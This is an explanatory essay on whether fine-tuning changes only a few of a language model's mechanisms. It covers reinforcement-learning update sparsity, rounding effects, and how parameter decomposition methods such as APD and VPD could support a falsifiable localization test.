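# Parameter decomposition as a test of whether fine-tuning changes only a few mechanisms

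## Fine-tuning updates, mechanisms and the claim of localization

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. Developers use it to turn a language model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or refuses certain requests. Fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how an input becomes an output. Many people suspect that these adjustments change only a few of the network's mechanisms and preserve nearly everything it could do before. This is the localization claim. A mechanism here is a part of the network's computation that does one job, such as recalling a particular fact, and that the network needs on only some inputs. If the claim is true, anyone who wants to know what fine-tuning did to a model needs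 to examine only a few mechanisms.

Testing whether fine-tuning changes only a few mechanisms requires a list of the network's mechanisms, and researchers have not agreed on one. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods that began in 2025, is meant to provide such a list by splitting a trained network's weights into simple pieces. It is not yet clear whether the pieces are good enough for this test. Researchers have made few direct attempts to fine-tune or edit a model through them, all small and recent.

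### Weight matrices and what an update does to them

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A matrix W multiplies a layer's input activations, a list of numbers x, to produce another list, Wx. The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one and can be written as UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors. Multiplying UVᵀ by x gives U(V·x). The dot product V·x measures how much of the direction V the input contains, and the output is U scaled by that amount, so V is called the read vector and U the write vector. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries and a rank of at most 4,096, but a rank-one matrix of that size can be specified with 8,192 numbers.

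The fine-tuning update is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights before fine-tuning, written ΔW for a single matrix. Since (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx, the update acts like a second matrix in parallel with W, with its own read and write directions. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes W and trains an addition BA, where B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows, so the rank of the update cannot exceed that number. The engineer sets this limit before training, so the low rank of a LoRA update is not a result of training.

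### Measuring whether the output changed

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much these probabilities differ before and after a change to the model. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's probability before the change and q is its probability after, and it is zero when the probabilities are identical. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and gives them 0.8 and 0.2 after the change, the divergence is about 0.037 in natural-log units. Cross-entropy loss instead compares a model's predictions with real text, by averaging −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. If a change only moves probability among tokens that did not occur, the loss stays the same but the KL divergence is above zero.

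In ablation, the experimenter removes a piece of the network, fully or partly, runs the same input again and uses these measures to see how much the output changed. If it hardly changed, that piece was unnecessary for that input.

Measures on the output can also tell more about an update than its size in weight space does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for whatever best predicts how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. In a small image-classification network, the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting. Three measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%. (In their language models the fit with KL divergence was looser, at 71%.)

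### Why neurons, heads and single weights make poor units

A network's mechanisms can be listed by the parts its designers gave it, such as neurons, each of which is one coordinate of a layer's activations, and attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information between positions in the text. A neuron-by-neuron description is accurate, but Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that it is longer than necessary and that many neurons take part in several unrelated jobs. They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Several neurons across several layers may be involved in storing this fact, but they contend that a single direction in the space of all weights implements it. On inputs where the fact plays no role, one could set the weights to zero along that direction without changing the output.

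Part of the trouble is superposition, in which a network stores or computes more features than it has dimensions or neurons by using overlapping directions. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, write an activation as a sum a₁f₁ + … + aₖfₖ, where each f is the direction of one feature, each a is its strength, and k is far larger than the number of dimensions. So many directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so measuring feature i along its own direction gives aᵢ plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap. The network can tolerate this interference because most features are absent most of the time. If two independent features are each present on 1% of inputs, both are present on only 0.01%.

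Changing a single weight can affect several features, as in a plane with three feature directions 120 degrees apart. If the first feature lies along the horizontal axis, raising one entry in the matrix column for that axis changes the response to the first feature by the full amount, and the response to each of the other two by half as much in the opposite direction. No update to this matrix can change its response to one feature and leave its responses to the other two exactly the same, because any two of the directions span the plane, so an update that has no effect on them has no effect on the third. Later nonlinear steps in a network can absorb small disturbances of this kind, so the network's behavior on the other two features may not change, but checking this requires looking at its outputs.

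Chen, Zhu and Wang earlier proposed fine-tuning only the neurons relevant to a task and freezing the others. Chen and colleagues now argue that dividing the weights this way cannot fully separate one task's features from another's. Their argument is theoretical and relies on idealized assumptions about how weights correspond to features, though the same difficulty appears even in the two-dimensional plane.

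### Three senses of a small update

A fine-tuning update can be small in that it changes few individual weights (coordinate sparsity), has low rank, or changes few of the network's functions. The localization claim is that the update is small in the last sense, which neither of the others implies.

In the same 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an update to every diagonal entry and no others changes one entry in 4,096, or about 0.02%, but has full rank. A rank-one update usually changes every entry. Its effect on function depends on the direction of its read vector, V. If V lies along the average activation, which nearly every input contains, the update acts on nearly every input despite its low rank. Adding a tiny random amount to every entry produces a dense, full-rank update that may leave every output unchanged.

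### The sparse updates of reinforcement learning

The senses are easy to confuse. In a 2025 study of reinforcement learning (RL), the updates were small in the first sense, because they left most weights almost unchanged, but about as large as possible in the second, because their rank was nearly full. RL trains a language model mostly on answers that the model itself generates, and raises the probability of those that earn a reward. Supervised fine-tuning uses example answers fixed beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were spread across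 nearly all the matrices. In the four models for which the paper reported rank, the updates' average rank was more than 99% of the maximum.

The team then repeated the training for two algorithms, freezing every weight outside the changed set. Accuracy matched or beat full fine-tuning on every test, and more than 90% of the weights ended at the same values as in full fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that RL concentrates on a small subnetwork, and suggested that this happens mainly because the model trains on text to which it already assigns high probability. They had identified a set of weight entries, although the word "subnetwork" suggests a functional unit.

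Much of the sparsity depends on rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant bits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) show in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size disappears when the weight is rounded to this format. For a weight of 0.05, the threshold is about 0.0002, while a typical RL step is around 0.000003. They found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% have the same bfloat16 value afterward. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small steps add up until some weights cross a rounding boundary. A comparison over a whole run therefore finds many more changed weights than a comparison over one step.

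Other measurements also suggest that the sparsity comes from the number format. In an eight-billion-parameter model, *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that only 1.27% of the weights that moved in a step still showed a difference in bfloat16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) finds the same gap in a 30-billion-parameter model under five RL set-ups, and attributes the sparsity to the conversion between formats. The most direct evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who ran the same training in 32-bit numbers and found that the sparsity disappeared while the models performed identically.

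Rounding probably doesn't explain all of the sparsity. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, confirmed that most of it vanishes at a higher learning rate. But they also compared five RL runs from one base model, with different data and algorithms, and found that the visible changes fell in similar places. In one layer the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They infer that the pretrained weights steer RL towards certain regions, and that rounding then hides the smaller changes elsewhere. The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, they count 53.8% as unchanged, using a tolerance that scales with the weight. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, use the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 on the same pair of models and get 77.36%.

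Even if some real concentration remains in the update, the choice of weights may not identify what the model learned. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and ran RL with a learning rate a hundred times higher. Nearly all of the 20 random choices they tried equalled or beat full fine-tuning, although any two had almost no weights in common. The models were small, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and training collapsed more often than usual. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) selected weights by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each weight. Training the most sensitive 0.1% recovered 85% of the gain from full training, well ahead of a random set of the same size, so some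 weights may well be more useful than others. Yet Zhang and colleagues grant that the useful set need not be unique, and if many nearly disjoint sets can produce the same improvement, a list of the changed weights gives little information about which function changed.

The rank of an update is also a poor guide to how many mechanisms changed. Full fine-tuning in RL produces updates of nearly full rank, yet LoRA could match its performance even at rank one, according to a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that Zhu and colleagues cite. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects an update's sparsity and rank. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain stochastic gradient descent performs competitively with the usual AdamW optimizer while producing far sparser updates of much lower rank. Updates that improve performance by similar amounts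 can therefore differ greatly in rank and in how many weights they change.

Wu and colleagues found that the updates of two separately trained RL models are nearly orthogonal in weight space, and concluded that such models reinforce different "circuit shortcuts" for the same task. They may be right, and they cite other work on activations in support. But the angle cannot establish this, because two updates confined to disjoint sets of weights are always orthogonal, whatever they do to the network's behaviour.

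Developers commonly release their models in bfloat16, and RL moves the weights by only about one representable step at that precision, as *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes. Subtracting one released model from another therefore gives a ΔW made of whole rounding steps, which can differ noticeably from the update computed during training.

### Parameter decomposition as a proposal for better units

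The localization claim therefore lacks a unit that corresponds to a function. Parameter decomposition proposes the parameter component, a vector in the space of all weights, as that unit. The components must sum to the network's weights, each should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. One research group has introduced three methods: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) in June 2025 and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) in April 2026. SPD and VPD build components from subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of individual weight matrices. Both methods allow more subcomponents than a matrix has rows or columns, so that they can accommodate superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced VPD, assumes that a typical network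 does not use all its mechanisms on every input; otherwise there would be no separable parts to find. It adds in a footnote that calling the components a network's true mechanisms presupposes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

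## How to turn the claim into a test

In their paper on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues sketch how parameter decomposition might help explain fine-tuning. Subcomponents, gradients and fine-tuning updates are all directions in the space of all weights, so one can project a gradient or an update onto the subcomponents. They expect this to show existing subcomponents strengthening, weakening or otherwise changing, along with new ones outside the span of the old. They also suggest running VPD on only the change in weights from fine-tuning, but they don't report trying either idea.

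The proposal is one paragraph long, and a test needs more detail. Mainly, it needs a definition of what counts as changing a mechanism, because the number of mechanisms an update seems to change depends on that definition.

### Writing an update in terms of the pieces

For a single matrix, the proposal amounts to writing the update as

ΔW = Σ aᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ + Σ (pᵢVᵢᵀ + Uᵢqᵢᵀ) + R

where both sums run over the subcomponents. The number aᵢ is a change in strength. A value of 0.1 makes subcomponent i 10% stronger, −0.5 halves it and −1 removes it. The vector pᵢ is a change to the write vector, so that the same inputs now have a different effect, and qᵢ is a change to the read vector, so that different inputs now have the same effect. To keep these apart from a mere change in strength, pᵢ has to be at right angles to Uᵢ, and qᵢ to Vᵢ. (Changing both vectors at once also produces a small product term,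 pᵢqᵢᵀ, which can go into R.)

The remainder, R, might be a mechanism that fine-tuning created, harmless noise, or a sign that the subcomponents are not the network's mechanisms. For models released in bfloat16, R will also contain rounding error.

The strengths aᵢ have to come from fitting all the subcomponents together, because subcomponents overlap. Take again the three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and let three subcomponents each read and write one of them. Suppose an update strengthens the first subcomponent by 0.1. Measuring the update along each subcomponent separately gives 0.1, 0.025 and 0.025, as if all three had changed. A least-squares fit of all three at once correctly gives 0.1, 0 and 0.

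A test of the localization claim should project ΔW, because the claim is about the net change in the weights over the whole run. Projecting a gradient is useful for seeing which way one batch of examples pushes the weights at one moment. Even for a single step, the gradient and the weight change can point in different directions, since optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient separately for every weight.

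### An example with two mechanisms

Let f₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and f₂ = (1, −1)/√2, which are orthogonal unit vectors. Let W = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ, so that one mechanism reads and writes f₁ and the other reads and writes f₂. Suppose that an input rarely contains both f₁ and f₂.

If fine-tuning makes the f₁ mechanism 10% stronger, the update is 0.1·f₁f₁ᵀ, which adds 0.05 to every entry of the matrix. This changes all four weights but only one mechanism, and the remainder is zero.

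Now suppose that fine-tuning instead adds 0.1 to the top-left entry and leaves the other three alone. Since (1, 0) equals (f₁ + f₂)/√2, this update is

0.05·(f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ) + 0.05·(f₂f₁ᵀ + f₁f₂ᵀ).

Only one weight has changed, but both mechanisms are 5% stronger, and these changes in strength don't account for the whole update. The squared norm of the update (the sum of its squared entries) is 0.01, to which the changes in strength and the remainder each contribute 0.005. When the input is f₁, the remainder adds 0.05·f₂ to the output. If write vectors are also allowed to change, the remainder counts as a modification of both mechanisms.

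However, the two verdicts depend on how we split W into pieces. Because W is the identity matrix, it also equals e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). With these pieces, the verdicts swap. The single-entry update now strengthens one piece and has no remainder, while 0.1·f₁f₁ᵀ changes both pieces and leaves half its squared norm in the remainder. W alone gives no reason to prefer either pair. We prefer f₁ and f₂ because the inputs contain them one at a time.

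Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone do not determine which one matches what the model does with its activations. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), narrows the choice by tying each piece to a feature of the activations. VPD narrows it by requiring that few subcomponents matter on any one stretch of real text. With either method, the number of changed mechanisms depends on the decomposition and on the inputs used to fit it.

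### Which weights to decompose

One can fit the pieces to the base model, the fine-tuned model or the update alone. Fitting them to the base model fixes the list of mechanisms before fine-tuning starts, so nobody can adjust it to suit the result. The drawback is that any mechanism fine-tuning creates can only show up in the remainder.

It is unclear how often this happens. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning strengthened existing mechanisms for entity tracking (keeping track of the things a text mentions) instead of building new ones. But *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports that the set of components a task relies on shifts during ordinary fine-tuning. It shifts a lot in the attention layers and much less in the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with them.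 The shift is smallest when the model was already good at the task. Pieces from the base model should therefore work better when fine-tuning improves an existing skill than when it teaches a new one. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to train only the weights relevant to a task. A model that performs a task badly may not yet have the relevant machinery, so the paper proposes predicting which weights will matter in the tuned model.

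Decomposing the tuned model gives pieces for its current mechanisms, including new ones, but we still have to work out what each piece was like before fine-tuning. If we decompose the base and tuned models separately, the differences between the two lists of pieces reflect both fine-tuning and variation between runs of the decomposition, which can occur even on identical weights. There is very little experience with this. In *SVD and VPD*, the blogger bigsnarfdude ran VPD on the full weights of a fine-tuned model, covering MLP matrices in five layers, and stopped after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps.

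Decomposing the update alone avoids the matching problem. It also makes ablation easy to interpret, because removing a piece of the update returns the weights to their old values along that piece. But the pieces may not be the network's mechanisms. The single-entry update in the example has rank one, so it can count as one piece, even though it changes two mechanisms. Cao and colleagues also mention an approach they call parameter diffing, which would combine parameter decomposition with existing methods for comparing the activations of a base and a tuned model, but they leave it to future work.

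The base model seems the best place to start testing the localization claim, since the claim is about mechanisms the network already had. Pieces from the tuned model or the update would then help interpret the remainder, R. If R is a new mechanism, one of those pieces should resemble it.

### Too little freedom or too much

The two-by-two example is too small to show a difficulty that appears at realistic sizes. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices containing about 28 million weights and ended up with 9,972 alive subcomponents. The comparison with fine-tuning updates that follows is not in their paper, but it needs only simple arithmetic.

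If subcomponents can only become stronger or weaker, each has one adjustable number, so the updates with no remainder form a space of at most 9,972 dimensions out of 28 million, or about 0.04%. An update in a random direction would have, on average, about 0.04% of its squared norm in that space and the rest in R.

Real updates favor directions that the network uses, because the gradient for a matrix is a sum of terms that each combine an input activation with an error signal. The subcomponents may well capture far more of a real update than they would of a random direction. But even a hundred times the chance level would leave more than 96% of the squared norm unexplained. If the test allows only changes in the subcomponents' strength and measures the remainder by its norm, almost every fine-tuning run will fail, including one that strengthens three mechanisms and disturbs everything else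 too slightly to affect the output.

Now suppose the write vectors may change freely. If the read vectors span the input space, any matrix of the right shape is a sum of terms pᵢVᵢᵀ. Every update, including random noise, then fits with no remainder, so a perfect fit would not be evidence for the claim.

The fit is also not unique when there are more read vectors than input dimensions. The three read vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so adding the same vector p to all three write vectors leaves the matrix unchanged. Adding p to the first write vector therefore gives the same matrix as subtracting p from each of the other two. One could report this update as a change to one mechanism or to two, and no measurement of the network could determine which report is right, because the weights are identical.

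The 67-million-parameter model falls between these extremes. The six matrices in each layer have a total of 6,912 input dimensions, but no layer has more than 3,709 alive subcomponents, so every layer has at least one matrix whose alive read vectors do not span its inputs. The query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes, never had enough subcomponents to span theirs, because Bushnaq and colleagues gave each matrix 512 subcomponents for 768 input dimensions. Even if the alive subcomponents were spread across the matrices in the most favorable way, free write vectors could reach only about half of the 28 million dimensions. That still leaves more than 14 million adjustable numbers, far too many for a good fit to be strong evidence.

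Much of the problem goes away if only a few subcomponents may change. An MLP matrix that turns 768 inputs into 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights. Letting ten of its subcomponents change their write vectors freely gives 30,720 adjustable numbers, or 1.3% of the number of weights, and limits the update to ten known read directions and a rank of at most ten. A stricter test would let each write vector move only towards the write vectors of the other chosen subcomponents. The leftover part of the single-entry update, f₂f₁ᵀ, fits this restriction because it combines one mechanism's read vector with the other's write vector. Within one matrix, ten subcomponents allow a hundred such combinations, including ten that only change a subcomponent's strength. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a similar restriction for training edits, using a LoRA whose read or write vectors must be those of particular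 subcomponents.

It also helps to judge the remainder by its effect on the output, since its norm is a poor guide to that effect. A remainder may hold 90% of the update's squared norm without changing the output, or hold only 5% and cause most of the change. Measuring the effect requires running the model with only part of the update applied.

### Keeping and removing parts of an update

There are two ways to do this. Let ΔW_S be the part of the update that falls on a chosen set S of pieces. In a keep-only test, one adds ΔW_S to the base weights and leaves out the rest of the update. In a remove-only test, one starts from the tuned weights and takes ΔW_S away. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, use both tests on fine-tuned image models, under the names retention and reversion. If M is a score such as accuracy, the results as shares of the total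 gain are

recovery = [M(W + ΔW_S) − M(W)] / [M(W + ΔW) − M(W)]

cost of removal = [M(W + ΔW) − M(W + ΔW − ΔW_S)] / [M(W + ΔW) − M(W)].

Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy from 20% to 80%. If the model scores 74% with only the chosen part of the update, that part recovers 0.9 of the gain. If it scores 35% with only the rest of the update, removing the chosen part loses 0.75 of the gain.

Both tests leave the original weights W intact and add parts of the update to them. Rebuilding the model from its decomposed pieces could hide the effect of fine-tuning, because a decomposition reproduces the network only approximately, and its error may be larger than the change fine-tuning makes to the output.

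The two tests can give very different results. If an update has two parts and either is enough to produce the right answer, keeping just one recovers the full gain in accuracy, and removing just one loses none of it. If the right answer needs both parts, keeping just one recovers none of the gain, and removing just one loses all of it. The first pattern occurs in practice. In one of Liao and colleagues' models, part of the update recovered 81% of the gain, although removing that part lost none of it. So a high recovery shows that the chosen pieces are enough, but the update may also have changed other mechanisms that do the same job. The claim that an update works *only* through certain pieces needs both a high recovery and a large loss when those pieces are removed.

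Even that would not establish localization, because a task score does not measure changes in other behavior. Suppose that fine-tuning on mathematics also makes a model worse at French. Keeping only the mathematical part of the update could recover the whole gain in mathematics without the loss in French. The chosen pieces would then explain the new skill but not everything that fine-tuning changed. To detect this, one can measure the KL divergence between the fully tuned model and the keep-only model on a wide range of text. Dividing it by the divergence between the fully tuned model and the base model gives the share of the behavioral change that the chosen pieces leave unexplained.

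In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a report from the AI company Goodfire, Mayner ran tests of this form on groups of subcomponents in the same 67-million-parameter model. He was comparing ways of grouping subcomponents and did no fine-tuning. For each group, he measured how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell when he switched the group off, how much of it came back when he switched on that group alone, and how much removing the group disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

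One of his prompts describes a businesswoman returning after lunch, and the next word should be "her". He grouped subcomponents that tend to be important on the same inputs. Switching off the relevant groups lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.24 nats (natural-log units), and switching on only those groups restored 99.9% of the difference between everything off and everything on. With groups from a rival gradient-based method, the drop was 1.66 nats and the recovery was about zero. The rival groups disturbed unrelated text less, but so would any groups that have little effect, so a low off-target effect counts in a group's favor only if the group also affects the target prediction as intended.

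### Choosing what to count, and on which inputs

Mayner's comparison also shows that "few mechanisms" has no fixed meaning until we choose what to count. A mechanism may consist of several subcomponents in different matrices, and the same subcomponents can be grouped in good or useless ways. Bushnaq and colleagues give a method for grouping them, but say they did not tune it carefully. The method also relies only on which subcomponents are important at the same position in the text, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions. Counting subcomponents is less ambiguous, but it may make one mechanism look like several.

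The number also has to refer to the whole set of inputs. On average, 205 of the 9,972 alive subcomponents are important at each position in the text. An update that changed 1,000 typical subcomponents would affect about 21 of the important ones at each position, so someone looking at one sentence at a time might conclude that fine-tuning had changed very little.

The choice of inputs can also hide mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million. A mechanism needed on only one token in ten million of ordinary text would fall below this threshold, but fine-tuning might make it common. It would be safer to fit the decomposition to a mixture of general text and text like the fine-tuning data, and to test on fresh samples of both.

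Fine-tuning can also change how the network uses a mechanism without changing the mechanism itself. If an early subcomponent starts writing in a new direction, an unchanged subcomponent in a later layer may become active on inputs where it used to be inactive. Only the early subcomponent counts toward the localization claim, because the claim is about the update. That is reasonable, but someone who hopes to understand the tuned model by examining a few pieces will have to examine the later one too.

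### Controls and a second decomposition

A large edit usually has more effect than a small one, whatever it contains. So when Cao and colleagues test an edit to chosen components, they compare it with the same edit to an equal number of random components. Liao and colleagues compare their chosen part of an update with random parts that have the same number of weights in each layer, but they let the norm vary. For a localization test, the norm should match too. One can take the update's part on k randomly chosen subcomponents, scale it to the norm of ΔW_S and run the same tests. Real subcomponents are better controls than random directions in weight space, because a random direction mostly responds to inputs that rarely occur and is therefore easy to beat.

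The controls should also involve the same amount of search. There are about 10³³ ways to choose ten subcomponents out of 9,972, so some set may do well on any particular test by luck. The researcher should therefore choose the subcomponents on one sample of text and test them on another. A stricter comparison would run the whole selection procedure on an artificial update of the same norm and rank. If the procedure finds ten subcomponents that seem to explain this update as well as the real one, its success on the real update is little evidence that fine-tuning changed only a few mechanisms.

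A second decomposition helps check that the result doesn't depend on the choice of decomposition, since an update can be confined to one piece in one decomposition and spread over two in another, as the identity matrix example showed. Repeating the fit from a different random seed is the easiest check, but a different method would be more convincing. ASPD is one candidate. Another is the method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025), which also looks for directions in weight space that correspond to subnetworks. Two of the paper's three authors also worked on VPD, so it is not entirely independent. Both decompositions should show that a small number of pieces is enough, and the two keep-only models should behave alike, but the decompositions need not contain the same vectors.

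### A claim that could turn out false

Before looking at the update, someone who fine-tuned the 67-million-parameter model on legal text could write down a claim like the following, which combines these requirements. The thresholds in it are arbitrary.

- Fine-tuning changes at most 20 of the alive subcomponents of the base model, counted over all inputs. Each may become stronger or weaker, and its write vector may move towards those of other chosen subcomponents in the same matrix.
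- The test inputs are unused legal text and a broad sample of general text, including code and other languages.
- Keeping only the part of the update on these subcomponents recovers at least 90% of the improvement in loss on legal text.
- Removing that part costs at least 80% of the improvement.
- Over all the test inputs, the divergence between the keep-only model and the fully tuned model is at most 10% of the divergence between the base model and the fully tuned model. This is the tolerated remainder.
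- None of 100 random sets of 20 subcomponents, scaled to equal norm, recovers more than half as much.
- The same thresholds hold for a second decomposition, with no more than 40 pieces.

Failing any of these would refute the claim as stated, but the failures mean different things. If recovery is high but removing the pieces does little damage, the update has also changed other mechanisms that can do the same job. If random sets of pieces do equally well, the result doesn't depend on which pieces are chosen. If the second decomposition needs 2,000 pieces, the small number was probably an artifact of the first.

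A low recovery is harder to interpret because the test assumes both that the update is localized and that the pieces are the network's mechanisms. Raising the number of pieces step by step helps. If recovery climbs slowly and approaches 100% only after thousands of pieces, the update is spread widely across this decomposition. If it levels off early at, say, 60%, the allowed changes can't express the rest of the improvement, which may involve a new mechanism.

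A planted update would help separate the two assumptions. One could strengthen five known subcomponents by hand, add noise of realistic size to all the weights, and check that the procedure finds the five. If it doesn't, low recovery on a real update is stronger evidence about the procedure than about fine-tuning. But a planted update cannot show that the subcomponents are real mechanisms, because it assumes they are. Testing that requires networks whose mechanisms are known independently.

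Researchers in this area have already published tests that could refute their own predictions. Mayner predicted that a grouping method based on Fisher information would recover the known mechanisms of small networks better than grouping by shared importance, and he stated in advance which result would refute this. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, the Fisher method scored −0.01 and the alternative 0.99, and he reported the prediction as refuted. He also stated what each test needed to count as evidence. For one comparison on the language model, he required 256 matched pairs of groups, found none and so drew no conclusion. A localization test needs a similar requirement, because a decomposition that cannot recover a planted update should not count as evidence for or against the claim.

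## Toy networks with known mechanisms: attribution-based decomposition

A decomposition is easiest to check on a network whose mechanisms are already known. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) using small networks of this kind, with 10 to 100,000 weights. If APD finds the right mechanisms in these networks, a researcher could deliberately change one mechanism and check whether only the matching component changes.

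### How APD works

APD splits θ, the vector of all the network's weights, into parameter components P₁, P₂, …, P_C, each a vector of the same length as θ. The researcher chooses the number of components, C, in advance. Gradient descent then adjusts the components to reduce three losses, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components:

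‖θ − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C)‖²

Infinitely many sets of components make this zero, and the other two losses narrow the choice.

The minimality loss favors components of which only a few matter on any one input. To find out exactly which ones matter, one would have to run the network with every possible combination of components removed, so APD estimates it from gradients. The gradient of an output, ∇fₒ, measures how fast that output changes as each weight changes. Its dot product with Pᵢ estimates how much the output would change if one removed Pᵢ. The attribution of Pᵢ is the root mean square of these estimates over the network's d outputs:

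Aᵢ(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ (∇fₒ(x) · Pᵢ)² ]

APD then adds up only the k components with the largest attributions, runs the same input through a network with just these weights, and compares the result with the original output. The difference is the minimality loss, and reducing it trains those k components to reproduce the original output for that input without the others. In practice, APD selects the largest attributions across a batch of inputs rather than k for each input. With k = 1.28 and 2,048 inputs, it keeps the 2,621 largest, so one input may get three components and another none.

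A single component equal to θ would make both of these losses zero, so APD also penalizes complicated components. The natural measure of complexity is the total rank of a component's matrices, but rank only takes whole-number values, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. APD uses singular values instead. These are the sizes of the rank-one pieces when one splits a matrix into pieces at right angles to one another, and the rank is the number of them above zero. The simplicity loss, also called a Schatten-p penalty, raises each singular value λ to a power p and adds up the results over all the matrices of the selected components:

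Σ λᵖ

Braun and colleagues used p = 0.9 for their larger networks. With this value, the penalty is 1 for a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 1, and 1.46 for a rank-two matrix with the same Frobenius norm and two equal singular values.

Components can sum to θ and still have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose every component except the last is a separate network, trained from scratch for one task, and the last is θ minus all the others. These components sum to θ, and each input needs only one of them. Braun and colleagues' definition of a mechanism rules this out because it requires that removing the unneeded components, partly or in any combination, leave the output unchanged. Checking every combination would take too long, so APD uses the attributions as an approximation. In some experiments it also trains the selected components to reproduce the network's hidden activations.

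### Where the losses come from

Braun and colleagues derive the losses from the minimum description length principle, according to which the best description of some data is the shortest one. Suppose that a network has 100 components and that we record each attribution with 16 bits. Listing all 100 attributions for one input takes 1,600 bits. If only one component matters for that input, we can instead give its number, which takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits, and its attribution, for a total of about 23 bits. A component of higher rank needs a separate attribution for each rank, so the description length for an input is

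Σ (log₂C + α · rank(Pᵢ))

where the sum runs over the components that matter for that input and α is the number of bits per attribution. The first term leads to the minimality loss and the second to the simplicity loss.

The same formula determines when two pieces count as one mechanism. Merging two rank-one pieces saves log₂C bits on each input where both matter, because one number identifies both, but it uses extra bits on each input where only one matters. If the two pieces matter equally often, merging therefore saves bits overall when the fraction of one piece's inputs on which the other also matters is more than 2α/(2α + log₂C). With 100 components, this threshold is 23% for α = 1 and 83% for α = 16.

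In practice, researchers tune α, which Braun and colleagues describe as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. A localization claim has to include the value of α, because the number of mechanisms an update changes can depend on it. For example, if two pieces share half their inputs, an update that strengthens both changes one mechanism at α = 1 and two at α = 16.

### More features than dimensions

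The first experiment used a toy model of superposition that Elhage and colleagues designed in 2022:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network learns to reproduce its input, x. In the smaller version, x has five features, each present 5% of the time. The matrix W compresses them into two dimensions, and Wᵀ expands the result back into five numbers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The larger version compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions.

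When only the third feature is present, Wx depends only on the third column of W. Setting the other columns to zero would have almost no effect on the output, because the remaining interference is too weak to get past the ReLU. The natural candidates for the mechanisms are therefore five rank-one matrices that sum to W, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, the standard way of splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces, can't find these five matrices, because W has rank two and the decomposition gives at most two pieces.

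Braun and colleagues compared each column of W with the same column of the component that matched it best. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger one. But the matching columns were too short, averaging 89% and 94% of the originals' length.

These two scores alone can't show that APD separated the mechanisms, because a single component equal to W would score 1 on both. Plots of the smaller network do show a separate component for each feature. But the components still sum to W, so the missing part of each column must be in other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that each component learns small amounts of the other mechanisms to reproduce the interference in the network's output.

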